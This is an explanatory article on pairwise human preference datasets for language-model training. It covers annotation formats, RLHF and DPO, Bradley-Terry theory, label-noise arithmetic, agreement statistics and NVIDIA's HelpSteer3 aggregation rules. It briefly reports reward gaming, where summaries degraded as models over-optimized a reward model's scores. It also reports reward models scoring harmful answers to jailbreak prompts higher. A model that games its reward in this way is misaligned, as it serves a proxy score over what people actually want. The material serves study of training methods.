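# Pairwise human preference datasets for training language models: how they are annotated, how large they are, and what rubrics do

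## What a preference pair is and how it is used in training

A pairwise human preference dataset contains people's judgments of text written by language models. For each of many prompts, a person, called an annotator, read two responses and marked the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's label make up a preference pair. The better response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Developers train chatbots and similar systems on these judgments because much of what people want from such systems (a clear explanation, a tactful reply, a story worth finishing) is something a computer cannot check with a formula.

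Developers use preference pairs late in a model's training. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Developers then train it on prompts with good written answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and after that on preferences. *Preference Learning (Or, How to Build AGI)* (Goldwasser, 2025) describes these as the three phases of training a model like ChatGPT.

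Three claims about preference datasets need testing against the evidence. The first is that it is enough for annotators to choose a response, without writing anything. The second is that a typical dataset holds 50,000 to 500,000 pairs. The third is that trained annotators choose consistently when they use a detailed rubric, which is a written set of criteria and priorities for the choice.

### One complete record

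Here is an invented record with all the usual fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Why does the Moon have phases? |
| Response 1 | The Sun always lights half of the Moon. We see more or less of that half as the Moon goes around us, and the cycle takes about 35 days. |
| Response 2 | The Earth's shadow falls on the Moon and covers a different part of it each night. |
| Label | Response 1 is better |
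| Preference strength (optional) | −2, on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to +3 (Response 2 much better) |
| Justification (optional) | Response 1 gives the right cause of the phases. Response 2 describes a lunar eclipse instead. |

Training needs only the first four rows. The format goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games before anyone applied the method to chatbots. Each entry in the database held two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and a label that divided a total weight of 1 between them. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, and a tie put half on each. If the person could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out.

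The two optional rows follow *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Preference strength records how much better the annotator thinks the chosen response is. The NVIDIA scale has six grades and no zero, plus a separate code for "Neither response is valid". Annotators also had to explain each choice in one or two sentences. The prompt field often contains a whole conversation, and annotators compared two versions of the last reply only. At least three people judged each pair, and the published label is a rounded average, so some pairs are labeled 0 even though annotators couldn't choose that grade. Wang and colleagues publish these ties but leave them out when they train on the data.

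Dataset builders use different rating scales. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert compares a five-point scale with a tie in the middle to the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which makes the annotator favor one response. According to his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces the grades to chosen and rejected before training and keeps any ratings separately.

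An annotator can also produce many pairs at once by ranking several responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

### Choosing compared with writing

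In its simplest form, labeling a preference pair means choosing one of two options, without writing anything. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal, then compared pairs of short clips, averaging three to five seconds per choice. Annotators make the same kind of choice between two written answers, but they need much longer because the answers take longer to read than short clips take to watch.

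The usual reason for asking people to choose between answers, rather than write good ones for the model to imitate, is that judging is easier. Someone who could not write a decent poem can often say which of two poems is better, and Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why preference data works so well. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviors that people can recognize but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. They used about an hour of human choices to teach a simulated robot a backflip, although it was unclear to them how anyone would write a scoring formula for a backflip by hand.

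In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behavior. They noted that this fails for yes-or-no questions, because an annotator who can tell which answer is right could have given it themselves. Evaluation is easier again when the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one. If the assumption holds, people could train a system to do things they cannot do themselves, whereas a system that imitates demonstrations typically does not get far beyond its demonstrators.

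The first strong evidence on text came from summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared model-written summaries with those written by the original posters. Annotators preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained on human preferences to the posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate written summaries. Part of the gain came from length, because annotators liked longer summaries and the models learned to write them. OpenAI's account of the same project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the larger of the two main preference-trained models won 70% of its comparisons with the human summaries, and 65% after adjusting for length.

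These results show that training on choices can make a model's summaries better than the written examples it started from, but not that an hour spent choosing improves a model more than an hour spent writing. Testing that would require a second model, trained on careful summaries that took just as much annotator time. Stiennon and colleagues did not build one because it was "prohibitively expensive". OpenAI also acknowledged that the Reddit users' summaries were a modest standard.

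Both of OpenAI's projects also used human writing, not just choices. The summarization models were first fine-tuned on summaries written by people. InstructGPT started with answers that annotators wrote for about 13,000 prompts, then used rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also doubted that comparisons are the most efficient kind of feedback, and suggested that annotators might instead edit a response or write a critique of it. The claim that people need only choose, not write, is therefore plausible for the preference step but much weaker as a description of everything they contribute to a model.

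### From pairs to a trained model

The older way of using the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that Ouyang and colleagues describe, developers begin with supervised fine-tuning to give the language model a reasonable starting point. They then use the preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well.

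Annotators take no part in that last step. InstructGPT was trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of annotators' judgments. This makes the method affordable, but it is also the weak point, because the reward model is only an estimate based on a limited number of choices. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models to pursue higher scores more aggressively, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the scores were inversely related to annotators' preferences. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from its starting point.

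Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, widening the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, describes the procedure as much like supervised fine-tuning with a different loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce). It adds that DPO still requires preference pairs, which is true because the loss is calculated from one chosen and one rejected response. The same file of pairs can be used for DPO or to train a reward model.

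Preference training is now one of several methods used after supervised fine-tuning. Lambert's talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (November 2026) lists it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a known answer to a math problem, decides whether a response succeeded. His RLHF Book likewise says RLHF is now "just one piece" of the process. Human choices are still used where no automatic check exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an engaging story, where no program can verify the creativity, pace or plot.

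### Chosen does not mean correct

In the invented record above, the chosen response correctly explains the cause of the phases but gives the length of the cycle as 35 days instead of about 29.5. The annotator may have missed the mistake, or may have seen it and reasonably decided that a wrong number is a smaller fault than a wrong explanation. The label is the same either way, and it doesn't indicate that the number is wrong.

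Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives shown, perhaps clearer or less incorrect, and that every response to a prompt may be wrong. A model can still learn from such a pair which faults people mind more. A strong preference does not show that the chosen response is good, since a response can be much better than a terrible alternative and still be poor.

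Stiennon and colleagues give a real example in which annotators compared two summaries of a post by a woman planning her wedding. She dreaded shopping for a dress because her mother had left when she was 14 and she feared breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned her trouble with the bridal party but added doubts about whether to try on dresses, which she had not expressed. The other was entirely accurate but missed most of the post, reporting only her fear of crying and giving offense. Four annotators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one, even though they had the original post to compare with. The researchers picked this example out of ten disputed comparisons to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't indicate how often such outcomes occur. OpenAI reported that the finished models could also still write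 inaccurate summaries.

Researchers who want to know whether a response is good in itself have to ask annotators separately. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they had annotators rate each response's quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, including whether it contained made-up facts. The "neither" option in the NVIDIA dataset is a cruder check of quality, and a single "neither" vote was enough to remove a pair.

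### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Most pairs have no answer key, so researchers usually judge label quality by giving the same pairs to more than one person. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. It was about 73% for InstructGPT's annotators.

That number flatters the annotators somewhat, because two people who clicked at random would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

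kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each pick the first response in half of the pairs and the second in the other half, the probability that both pick the first by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that both pick the second is the same, so chance agreement is 0.5. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

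This kappa assumes that annotators pick the first and second responses equally often. If both annotators picked the first response 70% of the time, they would agree by chance in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs, and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.36.

Datasets that record preference strength often report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Two annotators who prefer opposite responses lower it only a little if both chose "slightly better", but a lot if both chose "much better". Wang and colleagues calculate weighted kappa after removing outlying judgments and the pairs with the widest disagreement. A weighted kappa from cleaned data can therefore be far higher than 0.46 even if the annotators picked the same winner no more often. Neither form of kappa measures correctness, since two people who overlook the same mistake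 can agree perfectly.

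## Theory: what one choice tells a model, and what errors cost

### From choices to scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, if A and B are two responses to the same prompt, with scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, a preference with probability p implies a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). If annotators choose A 80% of the time, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

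A model's prediction of which response people will prefer depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score on its own means very little. For example, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), who released a smaller predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that their best reward model gave scores from about −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

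To learn the scores, developers minimize this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The loss is 0.05 when the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, and 3.05 when it scores the chosen response 3 points below. Each pair shifts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Surprising labels therefore change the model most, and some labels are surprising because they are wrong. DPO minimizes the same loss, but a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the frozen copy.

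One choice carries at most one bit. An annotator who barely prefers A and one who finds B appalling record the same label, unless they also grade the strength of their preference. The reward model therefore has to infer the size of a reward gap from proportions across many labels, and since most pairs get only a few, it must pool evidence from similar pairs. If clear explanations beat muddled ones 80% of the time over thousands of prompts, the model can learn a reward gap of about 1.39, even though no single pair in the data shows an 80% preference.

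### What wrong labels cost

In the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference for A means that 20% of choices go to B even when nobody makes a mistake. If annotators also misread or misclick on 10% of pairs, at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and the learned gap shrinks from 1.39 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. A theorem in *ROPO* (2024) generalizes this for DPO. Flipping a share e of the labels at random multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e.

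As long as the error rate e is below one half, A still scores higher than B, given enough data. Errors shrink the gap most when the preference is clearest. Flipping 10% of labels cuts the gap for a 99% preference from 4.60 to 2.11, and at that error rate no preference can produce a gap above ln 9 = 2.20. A reward model trained on such labels underestimates how bad the worst responses are.

Flips also raise the number of pairs that developers need. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a corrected loss for labels with a known flip rate:

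corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the label as given − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. They proved that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order (1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d/n), where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of adjustable parameters. Because n is under a square root, making up for the flips takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs.

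| Labels flipped | Observed share for an 80% preference | Learned gap with the ordinary loss | Pairs needed with the corrected loss, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 |

The last column comes from an upper bound for a simplified model, so it indicates how steeply the harm from label errors rises but does not predict the result for any particular project. The steepness roughly matches experience. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), deliberately flipping 10% or 30% of the labels slowed DPO training, and flipping 40% made the resulting model much worse.

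Randomly flipped labels do less harm than systematic errors because they cancel out over many pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on response length and created a false preference for short responses. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20% of the labels, a method designed to correct for noise did worse than plain DPO. Collecting more pairs from annotators who share a bias only makes the model learn that bias more precisely.

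### Using preference strength

When annotators grade how much better the chosen response is, developers can put the grade m into the loss, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better:

- Margin loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)
- Scaled loss = −m × ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The margin loss, which Meta's researchers introduced, asks for a gap at least as large as the grade. Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, which has about the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The difference is easiest to see in the numbers they worked out for pairs graded "much better":

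| Gap the model currently gives | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (right, by a lot) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| +1 (right, by a little) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 (wrong, by a lot) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model already ranks the pair correctly, but the margin loss still penalizes it fairly heavily. The scaled loss penalizes bad mistakes most heavily and gives less weight to slight preferences, where Wang and colleagues expect annotators to make most of their errors.

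They compared the three losses by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs and testing it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. The regular and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When the reward model was first trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the regular loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7. The scaled loss scored highest both times, but the researchers also used RewardBench scores to pick which saved version of each model to report, so differences of about a point are weak evidence. The choice of loss hardly mattered with DPO, where the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a chatbot benchmark, with an uncertainty of about 3 points either way.

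The grades are probably worth using if annotators already give them, but the gain is so small that it is unclear whether they are worth paying extra for.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The calculations above need an error rate, and builders usually know only how often annotators agree. A simple assumption connects the two. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two annotators each find it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

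agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for accuracy a gives a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would imply that each was right about 84% of the time. The expression under the root is the earlier kappa of 0.46.

Converting a 73% agreement rate into an accuracy of 84% depends on assumptions that preference data often violates. People who sell or publish datasets have reason to like the conversion because the higher figure sounds better.

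Many pairs have no right answer. If 84% of people really prefer A and 16% prefer B, two annotators chosen at random will agree 73% of the time without anyone making a mistake. They would also agree 73% of the time if everyone preferred A but 16% of the clicks were errors, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators always get half of them right and guess on the other half because the responses are so close. Average accuracy and agreement are both 75%, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85% from that agreement. To reflect these differences in difficulty, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates annotator error by flipping close comparisons more often than clear ones.

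Shared mistakes are worse still, because the formula overestimates accuracy when annotators agree on a wrong answer. It underestimates average accuracy when annotators differ in skill, though this effect is usually smaller. For example, an annotator who is always right and one who is right 73% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs, and their average accuracy is 86.5%.

### More pairs, or more labels per pair

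A dataset builder who pays for a fixed number of choices can label many pairs once, or label fewer pairs several times and take the majority. If annotators are right 75% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25), and a majority of five is right 90% of the time.

That is a clear improvement in the labels, but it uses up pairs. The (1 − 2e)² factor from the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved gives a rough exchange rate between noisy and clean pairs. For a budget of 30,000 choices:

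| Plan | Pairs | Wrong labels | Equivalent number of error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 25% | 7,500 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 16% | about 4,700 |
| Majority of five | 6,000 | 10% | about 3,800 |

If labels are the only cost, labeling each pair once is much better value. But every new pair also needs a prompt and two responses, and sometimes a person has to write the prompt. By the same arithmetic, three labels per pair are better value once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labeling it once. Voting does not correct mistakes that annotators share, however.

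When human labels are scarce, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) favors using the best of several candidates as the chosen response, which makes each comparison more informative. When labels are cheap, it favors collecting more comparisons.

Repeated labels can also identify the pairs that people dispute, a use the table leaves out. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each pair, kept the three most similar judgments, and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. Their reward model scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Putting the disputed pairs back lowered the score to 92.7, and using every judgment instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. This suggests that some disputed labels do harm. The study didn't test labeling three times as many pairs once each, so it doesn't answer the budget question. RewardBench also has a fixed answer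 for every item, so it doesn't measure how well a model represents real disagreement.

For training data, theory favors labeling more pairs over labeling the same pairs repeatedly, unless pairs are expensive to prepare. The builder still needs a smaller sample with repeated labels to measure agreement.

### How fast error falls as pairs are added

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved how the error in a reward model depends on the number of pairs. They assumed that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the numbers a language model computes just before its last layer. Training only has to find the d weights. If θ* stands for the true weights and θ̂ for the weights estimated from n pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

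‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C × √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² × n) )

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs and proportional to the square root of the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many pairs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Because the constant C is unspecified, we can use the formula to calculate how quickly the error shrinks, but not whether 50,000 pairs are enough.

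The term γ depends on how far apart scores can be. It equals 1 / (2 + exp(s) + exp(−s)), where s is the largest score the model allows. Increasing s from 1 to 3 means the bound requires about 19 times as many pairs for the same error. Intuitively, if one response wins almost every time, another label barely helps determine whether the gap between the two scores is 4 or 6.

Zhu and colleagues also studied rankings of several responses, the kind of data OpenAI split into pairs for InstructGPT. Fitting a model to the split pairs works, but fitting it to whole rankings uses the data more efficiently when there is a lot of it. In their guarantee for the split version, n is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are not necessarily 36 independent pieces of evidence.

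The theorem's error measure, written with double bars, gives more weight to kinds of difference that annotators often compared, so a reward model can have a small error by this measure and still be badly wrong about responses that rarely appeared. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible responses in which picking the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many pairs there are. With a more cautious rule, which marks down responses that have little data, the loss instead shrinks with the square root of n. They see this as a theoretical reason for the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during RLHF.

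Which pairs a dataset contains can therefore matter as much as how many it contains. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions. Accuracy ranged from 74% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, to 82% for UltraFeedback. Two properties helped explain the spread: how large the score gaps were, and how well the training comparisons covered the kinds of difference in the test. UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test prompts came from it, and another reward model had supplied the test labels. Still, an eight-point difference at equal size suggests that the number of pairs alone doesn't determine accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

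### What a single score cannot represent

All of this assumes that a single number can summarize how good a response is. Lambert traces the assumption to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximizing one number. He argues that people's choices in RLHF obey essentially none of the axioms, because the choices shift during labeling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

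Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example from voting theory. One third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Liu and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, some set of scores matches every majority preference whenever there are no cycles.

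It is less certain how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues found that, for three responses, about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. They also proved that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses to a prompt grows. The proof assumes that each person's ranking is drawn partly at random and that no response is overwhelmingly better than the others. People agree more than the proof assumes when some responses are plainly bad, so the theorem probably overstates the problem for ordinary pairs.

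Real votes contain at least one apparent cycle. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies three chatbots in the public Chatbot Arena votes whose head-to-head results violate even the weakest form of transitivity. However, the voters were comparing models across many prompts, not three answers to one prompt, and one model in the data still beat all the others.

When no set of scores can reproduce the preferences, Bradley-Terry training finds the closest approximation. In Pukdee and colleagues' test on artificial data with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was correct and 6.6 points when it wasn't. More data would not remove most of the second error. Two alternatives avoid this error. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response several numbers instead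 of one, which lets a model represent cycles. Nash learning, which Liu and colleagues analyze, uses no scores. It estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another, and trains two language models against each other, each to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. In the three-way example, the solution is to give each of the three responses a third of the time.

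A more ordinary difficulty arises when groups want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training record. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it gains users 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

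Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and every pair of responses compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of the vote against all the others. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from plain choices, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. Grades of preference strength might supply some of that information, if people with different stakes used the scale in the same way. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport, since they can help their favorite by ranking a rival lower than they think it belongs.

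Hidden context can come from the instructions as well as the annotators. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the combined file does not record which instruction each annotator followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the combined data, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

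| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the two and scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. The researchers then had a model predict a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the bottom of the range. This reduced the harmful choices to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Stating in the rubric which aim comes first would address the same problem before annotators produce conflicting labels. It would not help where people disagree about the aims themselves.

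For those cases, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) treats disagreement as information instead of noise. It replaces the single reward model with a small weighted set, so that if 70% of annotators prefer A, models with 70% of the total weight score A higher. The number of models needed depends on the desired precision, not on the number of annotators. The method learns from the share of annotators who chose each response, so it needs several labels per pair, which is the worse plan when the only goal is a single accurate score.

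## Builders' documents: how a pair is made and labelled, step by step

Builders who collect several labels per pair usually want one dependable answer rather than a record of disagreement. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, in which three to five people judged every pair, is a good case to follow because its builders explain their process, which is uncommon. Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

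### From a user's conversation to a labeled pair

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Coding prompts and non-English prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ends in April 2023. General and science prompts came from WildChat, which has about a million conversations and ends a year later.

The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, including some with about 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. Two different models answered each prompt. For most developers, these data are not on-policy, because the responses did not come from the model they are training or a closely related one.

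Many prompts were follow-up messages in longer conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers did not want ChatGPT's text in the dataset, so they kept the user's messages and had their own models write new replies in between. A user's later message can therefore refer to something that was only in the original reply. The researchers read about a hundred of these conversations before labeling began and judged the problem to be rare.

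One of the two sample preference records on the page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* seems to have this problem. The user quotes a line of Python and asks the assistant to change a "less than or equal to" sign to "less than". The quoted line appears nowhere else in the conversation, presumably because it was in a ChatGPT reply that the researchers had replaced. One response corrected the quoted line, and the other made the equivalent change in the program that annotators could see. All three annotators preferred the second. Their choice makes sense for the conversation they read, but the original user might well have wanted the first.

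Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. For each pair, the guidelines asked an annotator to do the following:

1. Decide whether to skip the task. Annotators skipped requests for unsafe content, for medical, legal or financial advice, and for facts from after July 2024, among others. The user's intent made no difference, so they also skipped a novelist asking how a character might build a bomb.
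2. Rate each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness.
3. Explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other response.
4. Choose the better response and say whether it is slightly better, better or much better. There is no tie, but annotators can answer that neither response is valid.
5. Justify the choice in 10 to 50 words.

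Annotators were allowed to search the web to check facts but not to use language models, and both companies took measures to enforce this rule. Without those measures, NVIDIA might have received AI feedback instead of the human judgments it paid for. Because of the first step, the dataset contains almost no human judgments about medical or legal advice, where a reward model's mistakes could be harmful.

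### Five labels become one

Suppose five annotators label a pair −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favor Response 1. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels that are closest together (−2, −2 and −1). Their average, −1.67, rounds to −2, so the final label is "Response 1 is better". The table applies the same rules to other cases.

| Annotators' labels | Three closest | Highest minus lowest | Average | Outcome |
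|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −1, 1, 2 | −2, −2, −1 | 1 | −1.67 | Labeled −2 |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Not needed | Dropped, because the difference is more than 2 |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Labeled 0; published but not used for training |
| 2, 2, 3, "neither is valid" | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Dropped, because one annotator rejected both responses |

In the first row, all five labels average −0.4, which rounds to 0. Keeping only the closest three therefore turns a three-to-two split into a clear preference. Wang and colleagues use the scaled loss, so this pair counts twice as much in training as a slight preference. If they had averaged all five labels, they would have left the pair out. NVIDIA publishes at most three individual labels per pair, so a developer who downloads the file would not see that two annotators disagreed.

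The rules also make the training pairs look unanimous. The scale has no zero, so three labels within 2 points of each other can favor different responses only if they are a mix of −1 and 1. The average of such a mix rounds to 0, and the researchers don't train on ties. In every pair used to train the reward model, the remaining labels therefore all favor the same response, even if the original annotators disagreed.

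The researchers drop a pair when its labels are widely spread because the task was probably too subjective or annotators missed something important. The rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it may remove evidence that people want different things along with annotators' mistakes.

Many pairs end up as ties. In the smaller HelpSteer2-Preference, where Wang and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure, 22% of the pairs left after the first filter were labelled 0.

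### Scales and ties

A choice between two responses is enough for the standard loss, and annotators don't also have to decide how strongly they prefer one. A finer scale records preference strength, but only if annotators use its grades in the same way.

In three of the four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference (general, science and code), the most common labels were near −2 and 2. In the multilingual part, they clustered around 0. Scale AI labeled the first three parts, and Translated labeled the multilingual one. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from the older ShareGPT collection, were easier, so the responses differed less.

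Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also labeled HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels clustered around 0, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever the cause, a "2" may not mean the same thing in every part of the dataset, but the scaled loss treats every "2" the same.

Builders also disagree about whether to allow ties. Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, offers a tie button, but Anthropic and NVIDIA left it out. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences.

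Annotators still see ties when they are forced to choose. Some annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference wrote that the responses were equally good, even though they had to pick one. NVIDIA's guidelines tell annotators to slightly prefer the shorter response when they see a tie. If three annotators do so, their labels agree, and the pair enters the training data as an ordinary slight preference. This replaces what might have been random guesses with a consistent preference for brevity, and the reward model is trained without any indication that the annotators saw no difference in quality.

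The tie rule still did not produce a reward model that favors short answers. On one benchmark, the model trained on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference picked the better of two concise responses 84.6% of the time. When the worse response was long, it picked correctly only 59.8% of the time.

The option to reject both responses also means that annotators don't have to prefer one wrong answer to another. One example in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The two responses are 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., but the right answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on the season.

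### Ratings turned into pairs

A builder can also collect a separate rating for each response and make the pairs afterward. Researchers made pairs this way from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four responses to each prompt. They used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response.

Converting ratings into preference pairs loses small differences. HelpSteer2 has both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could compare them. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is the best argument for leaving out the tie button, because annotators could often see a difference that a five-point rating didn't record.

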